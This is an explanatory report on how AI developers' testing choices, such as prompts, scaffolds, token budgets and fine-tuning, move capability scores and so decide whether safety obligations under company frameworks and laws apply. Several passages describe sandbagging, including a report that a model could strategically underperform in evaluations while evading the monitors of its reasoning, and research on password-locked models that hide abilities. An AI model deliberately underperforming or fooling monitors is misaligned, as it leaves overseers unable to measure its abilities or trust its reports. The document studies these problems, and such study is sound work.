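# How AI developers' choices in capability testing affect whether safety obligations are triggered

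## What is elicitation, and how can a test score trigger an obligation?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a policy that links such tests to safeguards. If a model proves capable enough, the company has to add protections before releasing it, and in some cases before developing it further. Some laws also place duties on developers of advanced models.

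The company that built the model usually also runs the test. It picks the tasks and decides how hard to try to get a good performance out of the model. This effort matters because a model does not show all its abilities on request. It may fail a task when given a bare question and one attempt, then succeed with a search tool, a better prompt or ten more attempts. *Elicitation* is the work testers do after training to bring out what a model can do, by prompting it well, giving it tools or training it a little further.

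A *capability threshold* is a described level of capability at which a policy or law requires something of the developer. Developers can't observe directly whether a model has reached the threshold, so they run a *threshold evaluation* to test for it. They also choose a *trigger score*, the test result they will treat as a sign that the model has reached the threshold.

### From a threshold in words to a duty

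OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity shows each step from test score to obligation. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

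For a High model, OpenAI must have security controls in place during development and safeguards against misuse before release. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

Neither threshold contains a number. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cyber threshold vague and says that models might give human attackers an enormous boost well before they "automate" anything. OpenAI itself decides how to turn the wording of its thresholds into tasks and scores.

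OpenAI did so in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the process (a *system card* is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards). OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. It then chose a set of tasks to test each skill. For finding exploits, it used professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to break a program or a cipher to retrieve a hidden string. For automating whole attacks, it used its own Cyber Range, an emulated network in which the model has to carry out a multi-step operation. For consistency, it used CVE-Bench, a public collection of real flaws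 in web applications.

OpenAI then chose the elicitation setup. For the puzzles, it gave the model a Linux machine with common attack tools and a *scaffold*. A scaffold, also called a harness, is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Testers also have to set a *token budget*, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI told the model in general terms what to do, but withheld the description of the flaw and the application's source code. It ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the benchmark onto its own infrastructure.

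The scoring rules differed between tests. OpenAI ran each puzzle 16 times and reported pass@12, where *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On CVE-Bench it reported pass@1 over three runs, because it wanted to know how reliably the model succeeds rather than whether it ever does. A stricter measure of reliability, *pass^k*, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Some tests elsewhere give *partial credit*, which means points for the steps a model completes in a task it doesn't finish.

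OpenAI's policy calls the trigger score an "indicative threshold". The clearest example in the system card is TroubleshootingBench, a biology test with 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI set its trigger score at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile result among 12 experts with doctorates.

In cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the trigger scores on all three tests. OpenAI regards passing them as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and it had no definitive evidence that the model was High. It treated the model as High anyway because it could no longer rule this out, and that decision triggered the duty. *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI page for software developers, explains that the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and set up automated monitors that divert high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

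The previous model had not triggered these duties. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* rates that model as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and the later card says this was because its operations were not consistent enough. Yet the two models did equally well on the puzzles, and on CVE-Bench they scored 90% and 87%. If both attempted the same 34 tasks three times, a gap of three percentage points is about three runs out of 102. The Cyber Range and other evidence also counted, so CVE-Bench need not have separated the two models by itself. Still, when scores are this close, a modest change in test setup could plausibly move a model across the High threshold.

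People make the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior OpenAI staff, reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study. If the model scored below the trigger scores on the automated tests, the group may also conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation. A low score can therefore end the inquiry before anyone has asked whether a better test would have produced a higher one.

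Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). The duties now applied inside the company and included isolated environments, encryption of the model's saved versions and monitoring of everything the model did with tools. The thresholds may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

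### What the score depends on

For a given set of tasks, the measured score can be written as

S = f(M, E, R)

where M is the model, E the elicitation and R the scoring rule. Only M is a property of the model. The testers choose E and R, and they can change either one while the model stays exactly as it was.

The system card reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time on one biology test, which lowered its published score. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts such answers as successes to avoid underestimating the model's knowledge. A hypothetical model that refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 50 of the other 70 right would score 50% if refusals count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. If the trigger score were 60%, the same answers would reach it only if refusals counted as successes.

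A developer can have good reasons for a testing choice that shifts the result. OpenAI ran another biology test, on published laboratory protocols, without letting the model browse the web, because the answers might have been online. This made the test a better measure of what the model knows but a worse measure of what a person could do with the model and a browser, which is closer to what the threshold concerns.

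*Fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on selected examples or rewards, is a kind of elicitation that changes the model itself. It still belongs under E rather than M because the question is what someone could get out of the finished model with a little extra work. Developers use it, for example, to make a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to follow requests without the usual refusals.

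Suppose E* is the best elicitation within reach of the people whose use of the model is the worry. The *elicitation gap* is then

G = S(M, E*, R) − S(M, E, R)

which is the distance between the score that better elicitation would reach and the score the testers measured. *Under-elicitation* is testing with too little effort or skill to show what the model could do in those people's hands. In other words, it leaves a large G.

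How good E* is depends on who those people are. A lone amateur can use published tools and tricks for getting round refusals. A well-funded group might retrain the model, if it can get hold of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry body on its members' practices, advises testers to match their effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. OpenAI's policy similarly aims to test with the model's most capable settings, a version that hardly ever refuses and the best scaffolds available, and to add fine-tuning if the company is going to release the weights.

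### Why failure proves less than success

A single success at a dangerous task shows that a model can do it. In one of the expert-led tests of Astra that OpenAI described, the model built an attack that broke out of a hardened web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. It matters little how many attempts this took or whether a different prompt would have failed.

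Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. It then built a set of 20 recently disclosed flaws and tested Astra on those. A success counts as proof only once testers have ruled out remembered or leaked answers. Even then, it proves only that the model can do that task, which may be easier than causing the harm described in the threshold.

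If a model fails, however, the testers have learned only that this setup did not produce the behaviour, and another might. Let C be the highest score the model would get with any setup the relevant people could use. If the testers used one of those setups, then S ≤ C, so the test gives a lower bound on C. But a claim that the model is safely below a danger level T needs an upper bound showing that C < T, and S < T does not establish that. For example, if S is 52, T is 60 and the elicitation gap is 13 points, the model passes as safe even though C is 65.

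OpenAI accepts this point in its policy, which treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". One problem is that E* keeps improving after the test. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a model may fail an assessment with today's tools and pass the same assessment with later tools, without any change to the model itself.

The usual fix is a *safety margin*, a deliberate gap between the trigger score and the capability threshold to allow for capability that the test missed. If T is 60 and the margin is 15, the duties start at a score of 45. This works as long as the margin is at least as large as G. Testers cannot measure G directly without E*, which they don't have, so they have to estimate G, perhaps from how much elicitation improved earlier models. The Forum suggests leaving such a margin, giving test results an expiry date, or both.

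A failed test is still useful evidence. A model that fails after weeks of skilled effort is much more likely to lack the ability than one that fails after an afternoon's. If it also scores very far below the danger level, no plausible gap between its score and its true ability would put it over that level. The Forum makes roughly this argument for letting clearly weaker models through on light testing. The lower-bound problem therefore seems serious mainly for models near a threshold, which are also the ones whose scores can determine whether an obligation applies.

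Light testing carries a risk. Developers often begin by comparing a new model with an older one already judged safe, and if the new one scores lower, they may stop testing there. That reasoning holds only if elicitation was equally good for both models. If the newer model had a worse scaffold, the comparison partly measures the difference between the scaffolds.

### Weak testing and sandbagging

A model can also score low because it deliberately underperforms, which is called *sandbagging*. This can produce the same results as under-elicitation, where the developer's testing is too weak. More time, better tools and more attempts tend to fix under-elicitation, but a sandbagging model may keep underperforming despite all three. Testers then need a method that overcomes the sandbagging. If they have none, OpenAI would assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's true capability.

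OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could strategically underperform in evaluations without being detected by the systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade the monitors in those experiments, so they are evidence that it can sandbag but little evidence of whether it would do so unasked. A tight release schedule alone can cause under-elicitation, even if the model cannot sandbag and the developer acts in good faith.

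### Three kinds of trigger

OpenAI's thresholds are an example of a test score triggering duties under a company's own policy. The duties apply only when the score is above the trigger level, and even then subject to the company's judgement.

A low score can also exempt a model from legal duties. A law or official code might impose duties on a whole class of advanced models from the start, but release a model from some of those duties if tests show it to be no more capable than one already accepted as safe.

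Other triggers do not depend on test scores. A law can apply to every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, or to every developer with more than a set revenue. These are crude measures of danger, since a large model can be harmless and a small one can still be skilled at one dangerous thing. But a developer cannot lower these figures by testing the model badly.

The developer's discretion over elicitation and scoring therefore matters for both kinds of trigger that rely on a score, and in both, a lower score means less work for the developer. Company policy and law also overlap more than this division suggests. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as both its official framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document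 also partly overlaps with its Preparedness Framework. A law can also combine triggers, using computation or revenue to determine which developers it covers and a test score to determine what they must do next.

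## How far do prompts, tools, scaffolds and token budgets move a score?

Without altering a model's weights, testers can change the prompt, the tools the model may use, the scaffold that runs it and the token budget. The clean way to measure the effect of one of these is to change it alone, keeping the model and tasks the same. Few published experiments do this. Some of the largest gains on record come from teams that changed several things at once, and some prominent comparisons are between two different models.

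### Gains counted in training computation

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put such gains on one scale. Ten extra points on a maths test and ten extra points on a quiz can mean very different things, so they converted each improvement into a *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation spent on training to get the same improvement without the technique. If training with computation C produces a model that scores p, and the technique lifts its score to p*, then

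CEG = C′ / C

where C′ is the computation it would take to train a model that scores p* without the technique.

The estimate for putting solved examples in the prompt, for instance, comes from comparing GPT-3 models of different sizes. OpenAI had trained every size on the same amount of text, so the training computation was proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model). On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter model did better with solved examples than the 175-billion-parameter model did without them. Since 175 / 6.7 is about 26, the examples raised the score more than a 26-fold increase in training computation did. On two other tests, the examples were equivalent to only about a 2-fold increase.

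Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They took most of their figures from papers by the researchers who introduced each technique, and those researchers probably chose tasks that suited it. The gains could also be narrow. Toolformer, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, beat a much larger model on maths and factual questions but got no better at translation. Its developers had also fine-tuned it to use the tools, so the result doesn't show what tools add to an unchanged model.

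### Prompts

A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, so a prompt that gets the model to write out its working gives it intermediate results to build on.

In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues reanalysed, researchers gave Google's PaLM models the same problems with an ordinary prompt and with one that included examples of step-by-step reasoning. On two sets of maths problems, adding the examples improved the 62-billion-parameter model's score more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model, which is about nine times larger. The improvement was smaller on other maths tests. The better prompt required no training, but it produced longer answers, so each question cost up to ten times as much to run.

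### Tools

A tool lets a model look up or calculate something it would otherwise have to guess. For example, many attacks on software depend on knowing exactly where a program keeps a piece of data in memory. That location is hard to work out from the code but easy to see in a debugger, which shows a program's state as it runs.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, designed Project Naptime to have models search for flaws in the systematic way a human researcher does. It gave models a code browser, a debugger and the ability to run Python, according to the trade site Cloud Wars. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score on a set of security tests published by Meta rose from 5% to 100% for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, and from 24% to 76% for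 more advanced memory flaws. Naptime also gave models more room to reason and sampled several attempts, so the gains can't be attributed to the tools alone.

Turtayev and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested how far ordinary methods could go on InterCode-CTF, a collection of high-school-level hacking puzzles, of which 85 were usable. In the original setup, OpenAI's GPT-4o could take ten actions per puzzle, and was shown only its last five steps and the first 500 characters of each output. It solved 30% of the puzzles in one attempt and 50% in up to ten. The team then gave the model its full history, more software and a fixed format for its replies, and prompted it to write down a thought before each action, a method known as ReAct. The team's first ReAct agent solved 83%, still with only ten actions per puzzle. Extra attempts can't explain the improvement, since ten attempts with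 the old setup had reached only 50%.

The final version solved 81 puzzles, or 95%. It had 30 turns, five attempts and a plan written partway through by a stronger model, o1-preview. The paper compares this with 29% in an earlier Google DeepMind study, but that study tested Gemini 1.0, so the comparison combines the effects of a better setup and a different model. Some answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data. An agent told to submit answers without solving the puzzles got nine right. Memorized answers would raise the score under both setups, so they explain less of the gap between them.

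The team also changed one thing at a time, starting from its best setup:

| Change to the best setup | Puzzles solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| No change | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No added software | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No fixed format for the model's replies | 73 |

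Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. The largest drop came from the lack of a fixed reply format. The scaffold had to pick commands out of free text, so a correct idea could fail because the model had written it in the wrong form.

The added software made a difference of only three puzzles, far less than one might expect after Naptime. One reason is that the puzzles were easier. Another is probably that a model with 30 turns and five attempts has time to work around a missing program, while a model with ten turns and one attempt may not. The effect of each choice therefore depends on the others, and cutting back slightly on several in the same test could lower the score more than these one-at-a-time results suggest.

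### Scaffolds

The scaffold determines what the model sees before each step and what happens to its output. A better scaffold might have the model check its work or compare several actions before choosing one.

METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested how much scaffolding affects scores on 195 tasks, including programming, research questions and a few security exercises. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4 with a simple scaffold and with an elaborate one that had better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate was 30% with the simple scaffold and 38% with the elaborate one, a difference that was not statistically significant. By contrast, OpenAI's further training of the raw model had raised the rate from 5% to 30% with the simple scaffold. With the same model, two popular open-source scaffolds did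 noticeably worse than METR's simple one. METR had tried only some of the available techniques, and it warned that the tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, where developers may have left more room for improvement.

In a newer test, METR (2026) asked whether its own general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back. Anthropic built Claude Code and OpenAI built Codex to get good programming work out of their own models. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model advise, propose actions and rate them. It compared the models' *time horizons* in each scaffold. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

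Neither product scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, clearly outperformed the scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. One likely reason is that people usually use these products interactively. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was present. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed its four-step plan, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR thought its adapted versions of the two products were still rough and that better prompting might improve them moderately.

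Scaffolds can still matter a lot for a well-trained model, even if the results above might suggest otherwise. One strong example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning benchmark, not a threshold evaluation, so no safeguard depends on the score.

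Those two scores come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the maximum reasoning setting, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added 36 points to Astra's score. Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The better setup was also cheaper, at $17,332 against $26,098 for the maximum setting.

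The difference is what information the model retains. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and uses *compaction*, which replaces older parts of a long session with a summary.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the problem two months earlier with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra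 are consistent with this result.

ARC Prize keeps both harnesses because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter seems the better guide to whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex and offers them to outside programmers, so a test without them would understate what an ordinary customer can get from the model.

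Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage.

### Token budgets

An agent uses tokens as it reads files, tries things and corrects its mistakes. If it reaches the limit before it finishes, the scaffold stops it and the task usually counts as a failure. A larger budget helps only if the agent can keep making progress, which is why tests with very large budgets also use compaction.

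The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has produced much of the recent evidence. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold, and added AISI's data from two sets of cyber tests. They gave the models very large budgets, recorded when each run reached its best score and worked out what the score would have been at every smaller budget. If run *i* ends with score sᵢ and first reaches it after κᵢ tokens, its score at budget t is

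Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging over all runs gives a curve of score against budget. The points on the curve all come from the same runs and differ only in the cut-off, so the method can't capture how a model might behave if it knew from the start that it had few tokens. Such a model might, for instance, hurry to submit something.

The gains beyond the budgets that evaluators typically use varied a great deal:

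| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
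| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The averages for Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath combine widely different results across models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Tokens also matter in software, although the gains there were small. Evaluators already use large budgets for those tests, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models stopped improving within even its small typical budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit.

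Hacking fits that description well, and developers also set capability thresholds for it. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests run with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The later study by McFadyen and colleagues included tests of ten models on 71 of AISI's hacking puzzles, and every model was still improving at 50 million tokens.

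AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so the score rises by an average of 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would reach a trigger score of 20% at around 14 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would record about 17.5% and conclude that the model was below the trigger.

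A fixed budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so an hour-long task may need millions of tokens and a week-long task billions. One of its simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. This is a problem for threshold evaluations because the more serious cyber thresholds describe long attacks carried out without human help.

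At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Testers need many tasks and several runs of each, so the costs add up, but they are not prohibitive. For a company deciding whether a new model could help someone attack critical infrastructure, cost seems a weak reason to stop at 2 million tokens.

### Do the gains shrink on newer models?

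Prompting probably raises scores less for newer models than for older ones. When Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate for step-by-step prompting with more recent models, they found smaller gains. Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, so a prompt that asks for reasoning adds less.

Larger token budgets help newer models more than they helped older ones. Older models tended to lose track of the task or fail to recover from a mistake, and more tokens only prolonged the failure. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that scores for the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while those for later models generally kept improving. Newer models also solved some kinds of task with fewer tokens and often gained less from repeated attempts, but they could also solve harder tasks, which need more tokens.

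Token budgets have a large effect on estimates of cyber ability. AISI measured the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter version of the time horizon. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Across models from the past year, the upward trend in task length was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer that keeps the same budget from one release to the next may therefore underestimate each new model's ability by more than the last.

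METR found little difference between scaffolds and ARC Prize found a huge one, probably because they compared different things. All of the scaffolds in METR's 2026 test were competent, while the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 withheld Astra's own earlier reasoning, which it normally relies on. If so, refining a good scaffold further adds little, but a scaffold that hinders the model can still hide much of what even the newest model can do. Strands Agents, which makes scaffold software, says its product raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%, but this is the company's own figure.

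### Scaffolds that suit one model better than another

A scaffold can also favour one model over another. In preliminary measurements, METR found that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. METR originally built Triframe for o1-preview, another OpenAI model, but considers it suited to reasoning models in general. Using either scaffold for both models would have understated the capability of one of them.

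The same thing can happen between an old and a new model from the same company. In its 2024 study, METR developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then applied them to the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. It warned that equal effort on the older model might have narrowed the gap between them. A safety test could easily have the opposite bias and make the new model look weaker than it is, because a team may have spent months adapting its scaffold to the previous model and have only days with the new one.

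Testers can reduce this risk by running each model in several scaffolds and keeping its best result. They also need to read the transcripts. METR reviewed tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffolds, and found that in some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks.

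## What does fine-tuning reveal that prompting misses?

Even with good prompts, tools and scaffolds, a model can score below its ability for two reasons. It may refuse the task because its developer trained it to turn down dangerous requests. Or it may have the knowledge but little training in the behaviour. For example, a model may know a lot about network security but have hardly ever practised running commands and reading the results. This lack of training can lower a score substantially. In METR's 2024 study, OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised its score far more than METR's elaborate scaffold did.

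### Refusals scored as failures

When a test counts only right answers, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from OpenAI, which was preparing to release gpt-oss as an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone could download and alter. One of OpenAI's tests, Gryphon Free Response, asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Experts score about 20%. The version of gpt-oss meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained both to comply and in biology scored above the experts.

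Testers who can't get past refusals have to assume something about the questions the model refused. Suppose it refuses a share r of the questions, answers a share a of the rest correctly, and would answer a share b of the refused ones correctly if it tried. Its score without refusals would be

S = (1 − r)a + rb

Counting refusals as failures sets b to 0, and counting them as successes sets it to 1. In the earlier example, where a model refused 30 of 100 questions, these assumptions gave scores of 50% and 80%. Testers can instead measure b with a helpful-only model. If that model got 15 of the 30 refused questions right, the score would be 65%, above the example's trigger score of 60%.

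Wallace and colleagues made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss by adding a round of training that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with some adjustment of the training settings, it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Testers need to check that these scores hold, because clumsy retraining can make a model less capable, and testing a weakened version would again understate what the original can do.

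gpt-oss never refused on the cyber tests, so removing refusals made no difference there. It refused often on only one of the four main biology tests. Most of these tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Stand-ins largely avoid refusals, but they are further from the harm the threshold describes.

### Demonstrations and rewards

A helpful-only model will attempt the task but may still do it badly. Testers can then train it on the task itself in either of two ways.

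*Supervised fine-tuning* gives the model worked examples and adjusts its weights to make similar answers more likely. The examples must be correct, and testers have to get them from experts or another capable model. If a few examples are enough, the training itself costs little.

*Reinforcement learning* doesn't require demonstrations. The model attempts the task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This requires a reliable grader and a model that sometimes succeeds, since training can't reinforce a success that never happens. Because the model has to generate all those attempts, computing usually costs much more than it does for training on demonstrations.

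Both fine-tuning and prompting can teach a model something new as well as reveal what it could already do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) illustrates this with prompts. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator may reveal that it knows French, while one that includes a French–English dictionary supplies the knowledge. By the same logic, a model that translates well after training on three examples almost certainly knew the language already, while one that needed a hundred thousand may have learned it during the test.

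The amount of training required can therefore help show whether fine-tuning revealed a hidden behaviour or taught a new one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested this on Gemma 3, a Google model with a known hidden tendency to express emotional distress. The researchers trained it to show that distress and, separately, to do two things they had no reason to expect of it: answer English questions in modern Greek, and mention birds in almost every sentence. They trained a small add-on to the model and limited how many of its parameters could change. Distress appeared fully when 5% could change, while the other two behaviours needed at least 25%. The experiment tested habits rather than skills, so the method may not work as well for distinguishing a hidden ability to hack from a newly taught one. *Excess Description Length of Learning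 Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a formal framework for the same distinction, but it is also recent.

Fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model things it did not already know. Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data so that the model never learns it, but someone who later fine-tunes the model can teach it that material. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering worked for protein models but would not necessarily withstand later fine-tuning.

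For an open-weight model, it makes little difference to the risk whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it, because an attacker could do the same training. The distinction matters more for a closed model, whose users can't retrain it.

### Experiments on models with hidden abilities

Testers can't tell how much an elicitation method has missed on an ordinary model, because they don't know the model's true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by building models whose hidden ability they knew. They took a capable model, such as a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for code, and trained it to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the model without using the password and measured how close its score came to its score with the password, which served as the ceiling.

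| What the testers had | Task | What fine-tuning recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct demonstrations | Writing code, maths | Most of the hidden ability, often from one demonstration |
| Correct demonstrations | Multiple-choice questions | Most of it, from a few hundred demonstrations |
| Correct demonstrations | Explaining errors in code | Part of it, from few demonstrations, but well short of the ceiling |
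| Demonstrations from a weaker model | All four | Part of it, and often far below the ceiling however many demonstrations they used |
| A grader and no demonstrations | Writing code, explaining errors in code | Most of it, if the model's poor answers were good enough to start from |
| A grader and no demonstrations | Maths | Much less, because the model rarely found a correct solution to reinforce |

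One demonstration can be enough, probably because the model already has two ways of answering and training only has to make it favour the better one. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the model's ability in the others, even when each subject had its own password. Reinforcement learning needed far more material. In one version, the model wrote 32,000 solutions over 50 rounds of 640 and trained on the best tenth.

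The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's early tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. If a new model is much better than the one it learns from, the training may lower its performance towards the older model's.

These results probably overstate how easily fine-tuning would recover hidden abilities in real models. The researchers deliberately trained the hidden ability into the models and put it behind a simple switch, so it may have been unusually easy to reach. The poor answers also imitated good ones, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on. In a toy experiment, models that had hidden the ability from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned to hide it later.

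Eliciting a capability is harder when nobody can write a correct demonstration of it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a model that could discover kinds of security flaw that no human has identified. Testers have no examples of those flaws to train on. Reinforcement learning might still help where a computer can check the result, for instance by running an exploit, but only if the model sometimes succeeds.

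Training can also counter sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that training on one correct demonstration brought out the full ability of every model its researchers had built to underperform. This is weaker evidence about models that sandbag of their own accord.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The password experiments used small models and ordinary tasks. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used fine-tuning to test a model on dangerous subjects for a real release decision. Developers had usually estimated the risk of an open-weight model by checking how often it refused unsafe requests. An attacker can remove those refusals, so the team tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss.

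They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the larger, 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss using the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

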